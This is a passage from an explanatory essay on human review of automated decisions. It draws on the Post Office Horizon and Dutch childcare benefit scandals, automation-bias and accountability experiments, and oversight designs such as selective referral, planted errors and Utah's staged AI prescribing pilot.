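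When the Michigan agency introduced the software, it also laid off hundreds of experienced investigators who knew why records disagree and could have helped to tell mistakes from fraud. Michigan's consultants treated the staff's reluctance to find fraud as a fault, but the final review suggests that it was often justified, since most of the reversed cases involved no intent to cheat. The old practice may also have been too lenient. According to Carr, the state's auditor had found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments and had failed to collect fraud penalties for more than three years.

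The Royal Commission wanted Australia's benefits agency to consult frontline staff while designing new programmes and to respond to their feedback afterwards. That could have exposed the averaging error early, because compliance officers knew that many people's earnings varied from fortnight to fortnight. Consultation would be less useful for catching errors that depend on facts about one person, such as a job that ended in June, because an officer learns those only by opening the file and asking the person.

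## Failures that happened with people in the loop

Two other scandals give reason to doubt that keeping staff checks would have prevented most of the damage from Robodebt and MiDAS, even though removing the checks let both systems harm far more people. In the UK's Post Office scandal, software calculated how much money each branch should hold, but people chose to demand repayment, prosecute and convict. In the Netherlands, software picked some of the families whose childcare benefits officials examined, but officials took the money back and judges let them. In both countries, wrong decisions stood for years.

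### How Horizon produced a shortfall

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, a sales and accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in British post offices. According to the Court of Appeal's *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), Horizon recorded every transaction and used these records to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should have. The subpostmaster who ran the branch counted the cash and declared the total every day.

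Suppose a branch starts the day with £5,000, takes £3,000 in deposits and pays out £2,000, so it should end with £6,000. A fault that recorded one £1,000 deposit twice would look the same as a £1,000 theft:

| | Software fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Correct balance | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Cash stolen | £0 | £1,000 |
| Cash in the branch | £6,000 | £5,000 |
| Horizon's figure | £7,000 | £6,000 |
| Apparent shortfall | £1,000 | £1,000 |

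Counting the cash again can't distinguish the two. An auditor would have to find out what happened at the counter.

Subpostmasters couldn't dispute a figure within Horizon. They had to ring a helpline, and the Post Office treated shortfalls they challenged there as undisputed debts. It made them pay at once or have the money deducted from future income. A branch couldn't start a new trading period until the subpostmaster had declared the previous period's accounts complete. Some who couldn't pay, and didn't believe the money was missing, signed false accounts to keep the branch open. Prosecutors could then charge them with false accounting.

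About 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), an appendix to one of the judgments in the case, lists 29 faults or groups of faults in Horizon. One affected branches from 2000 to 2010 and another from 2010 to 2015. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, found evidence that 22 had a lasting effect on branch accounts. Some of the others never affected the accounts. He called the first version of Horizon "not remotely robust". The online version that replaced it in 2010 was slightly better.

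Fujitsu's staff could also add, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely without telling the subpostmaster. An added transaction would look as if the subpostmaster had entered it.

Fraser found a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls, but the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Categories of persons affected* accepts that some shortfalls probably came from mistakes in the branch. Investigators therefore had to work out what caused each shortfall, and Fujitsu held the evidence they needed, a record of every key that staff had pressed. Fraser said the Post Office should have consulted this record whenever it disagreed with a subpostmaster about who was to blame. But getting it took time and money, so the Post Office relied on management reports that he found confusing and sometimes wrong.

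### What investigators, prosecutors and courts did

Most of the prosecutions that the Court of Appeal considered began when Post Office auditors found a shortfall. In England and Wales the Post Office brought the cases itself, as a private prosecutor, so the organisation that wanted the money also decided whether to charge someone with stealing it. An outside prosecutor would have removed that conflict of interest but might not have caught the errors. Public authorities brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), most of those cases also relied on Horizon's figures.

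Many defendants never had a trial that could test the figures. The inquiry's chair, the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, thinks lawyers advised many of them to plead guilty to false accounting. An innocent person could reasonably take that advice, because a theft conviction would probably have meant prison, while a plea to the lesser charge would probably have led to a suspended or community sentence.

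The Post Office then used the convictions as evidence that Horizon worked. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, its head of product and branch accounting, wrote an internal report on complaints about the system, arguing that the prosecution record supported the view that subpostmasters were guilty and Horizon was sound. But if innocent people plead guilty about as often as thieves do, a high conviction rate isn't evidence that the software works. The courts had relied on Horizon's figures, so their verdicts weren't an independent check on those figures.

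The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry estimates that courts across the UK convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence. Another 50 to 60 people, possibly more, were prosecuted but not convicted, many because a judge directed an acquittal. Families have attributed 13 suicides to Horizon. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, could not establish that Horizon caused all 13, but considers it a real possibility.

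### The presumption that the computer was right

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, a 1984 statute required anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission. The Commission thought the rule was hard to satisfy for large systems and did little good, because most computer errors were either obvious or came from data entry mistakes. The repeal took effect while the Post Office was still installing Horizon.

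The deposit recorded twice is neither an obvious error nor a typing mistake. A subpostmaster sees only that the money doesn't match.

A defendant only has to point to some evidence of a fault to displace the presumption that the computer was reliable. The prosecution must then prove that it was. But Fujitsu held the evidence, in reports of individual faults and a log of known errors. The Post Office had a contractual right to see both. The Court of Appeal was not aware that either had been disclosed to any of the 42 defendants whose cases it reviewed.

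Seema Misra was one of the 42. When her lawyers asked for Horizon data in 2009, Post Office staff objected to the cost, because the contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests they could make each year. In January 2010 the official responsible for disclosure classed an article about Horizon's reliability as sensitive, on the grounds that the defence could use it to blame the system. Misra already had the article, because her own side had supplied it. She was convicted that October. Most of the recorded incidents of one Horizon bug date from August to October 2010.

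The presumption made it easier to convict her, but abolishing it might not have been enough. Prosecutors already had to follow reasonable lines of inquiry and disclose anything that might help the defence, and the Post Office has admitted failing to do so in 39 of the 42 cases. If it had also had to prove that Horizon was reliable, it would probably have called a witness from Fujitsu. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, wrote that a Fujitsu employee had vouched for Horizon in several prosecutions without mentioning at least two bugs he knew about. A court that trusted such a witness would have reached the same verdict without the presumption.

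Organisations including BCS, the professional body for computing, have called for a review of the presumption (BCS, 2025). The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in 2025.

### Who knew that the figures could be wrong

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show losses that hadn't happened. It also concluded that some Post Office staff, including senior staff, knew or should have known this about the first version. Subpostmasters began complaining almost as soon as the system was in use.

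Even complaints with independent support failed. By April 2001, several branches had reported sales that nobody had made. Royal Mail engineers visited one branch and saw these phantom transactions themselves, but Fujitsu still blamed the people using the system. Fraser found that conclusion impossible to support.

In 2010 staff from Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed a Horizon bug affecting about 40 branches. A note for the meeting set out three options. Fujitsu could alter the branches' figures remotely, which might prompt questions about tampering. The Post Office could recover or refund the money through its normal processes, which might show branches that Horizon could lose data. Or the Post Office could leave the branch records wrong and write off the loss, although some subpostmasters might be owed money. According to the note, publicity could also affect current legal cases and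 help branches blame Horizon for later discrepancies.

Ismay considered an independent review that summer, but warned that the Post Office would have to disclose it in court. He wrote that if the Post Office seemed to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop, and the Court of Appeal might question past convictions. Every new conviction made faults in the system harder to admit, and an organisation in that position has a reason not to investigate, even if nobody in it set out to prosecute innocent people.

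The Post Office hired outside investigators, Second Sight, in 2012. The next year Clarke advised it to collect all reports of Horizon defects in one place, and staff began holding a weekly call. After the third call, Clarke wrote that he had been told of an instruction to shred the minutes. He replied that destroying such records could amount to conspiring to pervert the course of justice.

The Post Office defended Horizon until the judgment of December 2019, although it had agreed to settle shortly before. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal and rejected the other three appeals (Court of Appeal, 2021). The Post Office had argued that those three cases didn't depend on Horizon's reliability. Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024.

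About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation in mid-2025, most of whom had never been prosecuted. In *We apologise unreservedly*, the Post Office's response to the inquiry's first volume, Railton put payments at over £1.2 billion to 9,100 people, an average of more than £130,000 each.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry has not yet published its full evidence on who knew what. Williams wrote in July, in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (2026), that the remaining five volumes would appear together and were still some months away. In mid-November the inquiry's website listed only the first volume. The police investigation is also unfinished. At the end of November, headlines collected in NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News* reported that it was focusing on 15 suspects.

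### How the Dutch tax office selected families

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of what working parents spend on nurseries and childminders. The tax office pays it in advance, using the parents' estimates of their income and hours of care, and calculates the final amount later. From 2013 the office used a risk-scoring model, trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications, to help choose which applications to check. Applications with high scores went to an official.

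Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the official received the file but no explanation of the score. The official could check a parent's contracts and receipts, but not whether there was a good reason for the model to select that parent. An official who knows only that a file is high-risk may also mistake an ordinary gap in the paperwork for a sign of fraud.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data-protection authority ruled in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory. The tax office needed to know whether applicants were living in the country lawfully, but it could have checked that without scoring them on nationality. The authority also found that staff had themselves used nationality to search for organised fraud. It fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021.

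Officials selected some of the families who suffered without using the model, so a better risk score would not have protected them. In 2014, for example, officials stopped payments to families who used a childminding agency in Eindhoven. They suspected the agency of fraud and treated its customers as suspects too, without first establishing what each family had done.

### The all-or-nothing rule

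Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they couldn't prove they had paid their full share, the tax office could reclaim the benefit for the entire year.

Suppose a year's childcare costs €12,000. The benefit covers five sixths of that, €10,000, and the parents owe the remaining €2,000 but can prove they paid only €1,500. Under a proportional rule, the benefit would cover five sixths of the €11,500 they can show was spent, or about €9,583. The tax office would then reclaim about €417. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it reclaimed the full €10,000, about 24 times as much.

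Explaining the risk score to the official would not have reduced that bill. The official might have noticed that nationality had raised the score, but would still have found €500 missing. An unfair selection could ruin this family under the rule that officials applied, whereas a proportional rule would have cost them a few hundred euros and caused some worry. Parents whom the office judged to have acted with intent or gross negligence also lost access to an ordinary payment plan.

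Parents could object to the decision and then go to court. But the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the tax office's reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the law did allow a proportional approach. The statute had not changed, so the judges could have reached this conclusion earlier.

The tax office had also received earlier warnings from inside and outside. In March 2017 one of its lawyers advised that it had treated the Eindhoven families wrongly and should compensate them, but managers did not follow the advice. That August the national ombudsman published a critical report on the treatment of 232 families and called for compensation.

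*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report from December 2020, found that officials, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all contributed to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law* (2024), looked at anti-fraud policy more widely and warned that the same thing could happen again. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had asked the government to assess their cases, and it had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims, each entitled to at least €30,000.

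### Where review broke down

| | Horizon | Dutch childcare benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent evidence** | Fujitsu held a record of every keystroke, but the Post Office seldom used it to settle disputes | Families had contracts and receipts, but one gap could outweigh the rest |
| **Authority to stop** | Post Office managers and prosecutors had it | Senior officials and ministers had it, while caseworkers were expected to apply the rule |
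| **Incentive to stop** | Admitting a fault would put past and current prosecutions at risk | Politicians wanted a hard line on fraud, especially after a benefits scandal in 2013 |
| **A way to be heard** | A helpline that recorded disputes as debts, then a court that lacked the error logs | Objections and appeals, which courts judged under the harsh rule until 2019 |
| **Error reports added up** | Fujitsu logged faults across branches, but defendants didn't see the logs | The ombudsman and a staff lawyer saw a pattern in 2017, but the tax office kept its policy |

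Someone in both countries had compiled the error reports, which makes these failures harder to fix than a lack of information. A subpostmaster with one shortfall couldn't know that 40 other branches had the same bug, but people at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew. A central register of errors would not have helped much if the same managers had controlled it. The totals needed to reach someone who could act on them without being embarrassed by them, such as a court or an outside auditor.

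The subpostmasters and parents had the most reason to stop the process but no power to do so. Managers had the power, but would have had to admit to earlier mistakes. Subpostmasters were held accountable, and could lose their homes and go to prison, but they couldn't inspect the software. This put them in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

### Whether a person would have prevented the harm

These cases show that having a person make the decision is not enough. A Horizon conviction could involve an auditor, an investigator, a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and a judge. If each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a false shortfall, only about 3% of false shortfalls would have got past all five. But their chances weren't independent, because they were all working from the same figure, and adding a sixth person who trusted Horizon would have changed little.

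The main laws on automated decisions might not have helped either. Horizon produced a balance but didn't recommend prosecuting anyone. People concluded that someone had stolen the difference. Britain's current safeguards for automated decisions apply only when no person is meaningfully involved, and several people took part in each of these prosecutions.

Defenders of human review can reply that the reviewers didn't meet the EDPS's four conditions. This is a fair defence of the Dutch caseworkers, who lacked information about the selection and the freedom to depart from the recovery rule. It is weaker for the Post Office's managers, who could intervene, demand Fujitsu's records and drop a case. The condition they most clearly failed was having intentions that fit the role. It is much harder for a law to guarantee that reviewers want to find errors than to guarantee them access and authority.

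People also made some of the consequences worse than the software alone would have. If Horizon had automatically deducted every shortfall from the subpostmaster's income, innocent people would still have lost money, but they would not have gone to prison, because it was people who treated the shortfalls as theft.

### Whether human review is useless

People can still catch such errors. The Royal Mail engineers recognised phantom transactions because they went to the branch and watched. Second Sight concluded that Horizon could be systemically flawed from a user's point of view. Fraser heard from experts and compared the Post Office's claims with its internal documents. The Dutch ombudsman looked at how officials had treated families as well as whether the paperwork was complete. All of them had evidence besides the disputed figure or file, and none had brought the cases they were examining.

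Clarke's advice may have stopped some of the harm. In July 2013, he told the Post Office that it should not use the Fujitsu witness again and had to tell defendants about the bugs. The Post Office's prosecutions based on Horizon data lasted until that autumn, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. The timing suggests that his advice mattered, though Second Sight was also investigating by then. The advice did much less for people who had already been convicted. Clarke said that they too were entitled to know about the bugs, but the Post Office didn't disclose his advice until November 2020.

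That 50 to 60 defendants were not convicted is weak evidence that review worked. Some judges and juries may have doubted Horizon, but others may have acquitted for unrelated reasons. The defendants still often lost their reputation and income.

The two scandals show that review by many people, over many years, can leave a serious error in place when those who could correct it have strong reasons not to. They can't show how often human review fails. Both became famous because review failed for so long, but when a branch manager spots a double entry and gets it corrected the same day, no public report follows. To estimate how often review works, researchers would need a random sample of disputed shortfalls or benefit decisions, including those that staff quietly put right.

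## Which arrangements make oversight work

Experiments suggest that accountability helps only in some forms, and that much depends on how an agency organises the review. People who favour giving a person the final say assume that people take more care over decisions they have to answer for. Post Office staff and Dutch caseworkers did have to answer to someone, but usually to managers who expected them to recover the money.

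### What people have to answer for

*Automation*, a report for NASA by the psychologist Linda Skitka, describes one experiment on automation bias in which 80 students steered a simulated flight with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that told them when to press a button, and they knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of them, while students without it missed 0.2. The aid also gave six instructions that the other instruments contradicted, and students followed about two-thirds of them. The aid still raised the average score from 84 to 89 correct responses out of 100.

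In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick made some participants in a flight simulation justify how they had performed. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that participants made fewer errors of both kinds and did better overall when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This gave them a reason to check the gauges. An agency that judges caseworkers by how many cases they close doesn't give them a similar reason to check.

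*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who were accountable.

Professional pilots responded less to being held accountable. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Most pilots probably already feel responsible for a flight, so an experimenter can do little to increase that feeling.

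Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the wider research, which distinguishes between accountability for the process and for the outcome. For example, a caseworker may have to show how they reached a decision, or may get credit or blame for how the case turns out.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reports that most experiments favour process accountability, in which people answer for their method rather than their results. People who had to explain their method searched for information more thoroughly, estimated probabilities better and were less likely to keep putting money into a failing project. One explanation is that people think rigidly when they fear a bad result and feel safer when a sound method will protect them. The paper also describes a 1986 experiment in which people who had to answer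 for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the researchers had given them, and tried to find something better. If nothing better is available, such outcome accountability encourages people to override the formula without good reason.

Other results are less favourable to process accountability. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) found that process accountability improved judgment on fairly simple tasks but not on complex ones, where the meaning of one fact depends on others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit. In a forecasting study, *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), people who answered for both process and outcome were more accurate than those who answered only for process.

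Laboratory experiments may also overstate the benefits of process accountability. As Patil and colleagues point out, participants usually didn't know which methods their evaluators would approve of, so they had to think of a method they could defend to anyone. Real agencies tell staff what counts as good procedure, and staff can satisfy the agency by following a bad procedure. For example, a Dutch caseworker who reclaimed a year's childcare benefit because of €500 could have shown that every step was correct.

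Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. Accountability helps when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. The Post Office's managers were in nearly the opposite position, because they knew what their organisation wanted to hear and had years of prosecutions to defend.

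### Fear of blame

How much people blame someone for a mistake depends partly on what the machine recommended. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people. Participants blamed radiologists more for missing an abnormality if AI had detected it.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, told 2,808 people in the US and Germany about an imaginary doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable the doctor's decision was. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted the advice and 4.74 to one who rejected it. Ratings by German doctors, who advise courts in such cases, showed a similar gap. When the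 AI had recommended an unusual dose, the doctor got about the same rating for accepting it as for rejecting it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit therefore has a reason to accept standard advice even for a patient who needs a different dose.

Kentucky offers more evidence that a recommendation can shield judges from blame, because judges there could already see risk scores before the state added recommendations in 2011. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, looked at defendants on minor charges who had no risk factors. Judges learned almost nothing new about these people from the score, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points after the recommendations were added.

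More public scrutiny doesn't necessarily help. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed an algorithm's advice to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed.

People can also ignore a machine's advice because they worry about how they look. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) points out that someone who always follows the advice may seem lazy or unnecessary, while someone who rarely follows it may seem hostile to new technology. A manager who wants staff to use their judgment could therefore reward overrides whether or not they improve the decision.

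One remedy is to require reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. Sánchez supports a proposal that clinicians record a justification either way, and that it be more than the software's recommendation. Publishing the software's error rate may also help. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an earlier experiment in which mock jurors were more forgiving of radiologists when they knew how often the AI was wrong.

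### Judging before seeing the advice

An agency can ask people to record their own judgment before they see the system's advice, so that they can't anchor on it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) suggests this for decisions that aren't urgent. The agency can also use the record to measure how accurate each person is alone, and how often people change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

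In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. Recording an answer first can therefore reduce automation bias, but it can also make people reject more good advice. It makes most sense where reviewers have information the software lacks. The Kenyan clinic trial showed that it doesn't guarantee protection against bad advice.

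Reading a scan before seeing the AI's result may also make it easier to disagree with the AI. Penn State describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% faulted the radiologist who read the scan only after the flag, compared with 53% for one who read it both before and after. Since the second radiologist also read the scan twice, the extra reading may have impressed jurors, rather than its timing.

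### Sending people the doubtful cases

Under selective referral, software settles the cases it is confident about and sends the rest to a person. The earlier condition for worthwhile review also gives a rule for choosing them. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right about a particular case. A reviewer who reverses a share *c* of its errors and *w* of its correct answers, at a cost of *k* per review when an error costs *L*, is worth using if

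*p* < (*c* − *k*/*L*) / (*c* + *w*)

Suppose a review costs £5, an error costs £500, and the reviewer corrects 40% of the machine's errors but changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The agency should then refer cases in which the machine is less than about 87% likely to be right. If the reviewer changed 20% of correct answers to wrong ones, the threshold would fall to 65%.

Referral also makes a reviewer's suspicions more reliable. The reviewer in an earlier example suspected 80% of errors and 10% of correct answers. When 2% of cases were wrong, only about 14% of those suspicions were correct. If 40% of the referred cases are wrong, about 84% of the suspicions are correct.

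The rule fails if the machine's confidence scores are misleading. About 87% of the decisions it rates at 87% confidence should turn out to be right, and an agency has to check this on its own cases. Software also tends to miss unusual cases, so an agency can refer some to people because of particular facts, such as income records that conflict with what the applicant declared, an example the EDPS gives. Robodebt treated such a conflict as grounds for a debt. Having people review a small random share of the high-confidence cases would help to reveal errors among them.

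Cases the software is unsure about may be just as hard for a person. *Enhancing the Reliability and Accuracy of AI-Enabled Diagnosis via Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that addresses this by using past scans with known results to learn when clinicians are more reliable than the software. Compared with ordinary double reading of British mammograms, the method produced 25% fewer false positives without missing more cancers, and cut clinicians' work by 66%.

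These gains were simulated using old scans that radiologists had read as part of their normal work. The radiologists might read differently if they knew that every scan they received was doubtful. MASAI tested a related way of sorting scans on real patients, but a radiologist still read every scan.

### Two independent readings

A second reviewer can either check the first reviewer's decision or judge the case without knowing what the first decided. The EDPS notes that judging the case independently keeps the first decision from biasing the second. Cummings warns that people often make less effort in groups because each feels less responsible. Adding a second reviewer may therefore achieve little. In another of Skitka's flight simulations, two-person crews missed events and followed wrong instructions about as often as people working alone.

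The agency also has to decide what happens when the reviewers disagree. Suppose the machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases right, and each reviewer again catches 40% of errors and spoils 5% of correct answers. If their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Who can override | Errors put right | Correct answers spoiled | Correct after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 40 | 45 | 895 |
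| Either of two reviewers | 64 | 88 | 876 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 16 | 2 | 914 |

A reviewer whose overrides make decisions worse can improve them if a second reviewer must agree to each override, because two people seldom wrongly override the same decision. But requiring agreement leaves 84 of the machine's 100 errors uncorrected. If those errors are missed brain bleeds, letting either reviewer flag a scan alone could be worth the extra false alarms.

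The calculation depends on the reviewers being independent. Two caseworkers are not independent if they read the same file, just as the people who relied on Horizon's figures were not. It may be better for one caseworker to read the file and the other to speak to the applicant.

### Planted errors

An agency that never learns the right answers can still plant deliberate errors and measure how many its reviewers catch. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons and other threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times. The EDPS recommends it because it keeps screeners alert and shows them immediately whether they caught the threat.

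Planting errors also makes errors more common. In the earlier example, adding 30 planted errors to a batch of 1,000 cases with 20 real ones would raise the share of suspicions that are justified from 14% to 29%.

The number of planted errors limits how much the agency learns. A reviewer who catches 14 of 20 could have a true catch rate from about 48% to 85%. If they catch 70 of 100, the range narrows to about 60% to 78%. An agency with many reviewers could pool their results to judge the system, but it would need more planted errors per reviewer to compare individuals fairly.

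An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers must make them resemble real ones. A caseworker who spots an impossible birth date may still miss wages averaged over the wrong weeks. The agency should also include cases that the software got right, or it will reward reviewers who object to everything. It has to remove every planted case before the case can affect a real person.

### Feedback on past overrides

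Feedback could teach reviewers when to trust the machine, but researchers have rarely studied how this happens. Berger and colleagues found 10 papers with feedback, only three of which tracked how people's use of the advice changed during the experiment. They also examined detailed data from three studies, in which participants gradually learned to follow a more accurate machine only when the task gave them useful clues.

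Each month an agency could pick some overrides and some acceptances at random, have someone investigate them thoroughly, and tell the reviewer the results. In yes-or-no cases, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right, so a reviewer who was right in only 15 of 40 would learn that those overrides had made the decisions less accurate. Investigating only the overrides would miss the errors the reviewer accepted.

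Such feedback is much easier to give in a benefits office than in a bail court, because a payslip or a phone call may settle a question about benefits.

### Time and caseload limits

These methods work only if reviewers have time to use them. Cummings describes US Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British and an American plane during the Iraq war, killing three people. The operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's decision, which left little chance to look for other evidence. Confusing displays and poor training also contributed to the shootdowns.

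An agency can work out caseload limits before a system starts. Suppose software produces 20,000 cases a week, the rate at which Robodebt sent letters, and a proper review takes 15 minutes. The agency needs about 133 full-time reviewers. If it has 20, they can spend a little over two minutes on each case. The agency could slow the software down, or use selective referral and admit that nobody reviews the other cases.

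Programming offers a recent test of review under high volume, because AI lets developers write code much faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed didn't rise.

This is encouraging, but with twice as many changes, the same reversal rate still means twice as many reversals. The measure also counts only faults that somebody notices and fixes by undoing the whole change. A developer might instead repair the fault with another change, and a security flaw might go unnoticed for years. Suppose 4% of changes used to be faulty and the firm noticed and reversed half of them. If reviewers now hurry, so that 6% are faulty, and the firm notices and reverses only a third of those, the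 reversal rate is 2% both times. To check for this, the firm could have experts re-examine a random sample of old and new changes without telling them which is which.

Even if quality did hold up, the result might not carry over to welfare decisions. Programmers can run automatic tests and often undo a bad change in minutes, but someone wrongly refused a benefit may lose their home before the agency corrects the mistake.

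### The power to stop a system

A reviewer who keeps correcting the same fault needs someone who can stop the software from producing it. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades. The EDPS reports that about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

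Stopping a system is expensive and embarrassing, so the people who run it will be tempted to wait for more evidence. An agency can make it harder to delay by setting the conditions for suspension in advance. For example, it could check 100 random decisions and suspend the software if three or more are wrong. This rule would stop a system with a 5% error rate about 88% of the time, and one with a 1% error rate about 8% of the time. A stricter limit would stop more bad systems but also more good ones.

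The person who applies the rule shouldn't depend on the system's success. The EDPS describes Laux's proposal to build distrust of overseers into the institution by rotating them, having several people decide together and letting those affected go to court. None of this would have helped a caseworker in Michigan much unless the agency also had to respond when staff reported a fault.

### Loosening oversight in steps

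A new system has no track record, so an agency can begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah began a pilot of this kind on 5 October 2026. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes the pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

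For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before the AI issues it. From then until the 500th patient, the physician reviews each prescription after it is issued, and after that checks only a weekly sample. The physician can therefore prevent harm only during the first stage, because later reviews happen after the prescriptions have been issued.

If a share *e* of prescriptions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* includes at least one error is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The table uses an error rate of 1%. The last column assumes that the physician recognises only half of the errors.

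| Prescriptions reviewed | Chance that the sample includes an error | Chance that the physician finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 20 | 18% | 10% |
| 50 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
| 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 500 | 99% | 92% |

If the error rate were 1%, even a perfect reviewer would have more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors among the first 100 patients. Finding no errors in 100 cases rules out rates above about 3%, but not a rate of 1%. After 500 cases without an error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. If the physician then checked 20 prescriptions a week, it would take about 15 weeks to have a 95% chance of checking at least one error at the 1% rate.

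Finding one error in 100 is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. Utah would have to decide in advance how many errors, and of what kind, should send the pilot back to the previous stage.

Random samples are also likely to miss rare but serious harm. If one prescription in 10,000 causes a severe reaction, a sample of 500 has about a 5% chance of including one. Restricting the AI to skin treatments limits the damage, and patients need an easy way to report problems. The EDPS recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the software's confidence is low, and making sure samples cover different groups of people.

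Utah's early stages also test only the software in use at the time. If the company changes the model after the 500th patient, the new version could make errors that the old one didn't, and a small weekly sample might take months to reveal them. A substantial change would be a good reason to have a physician approve every prescription again.
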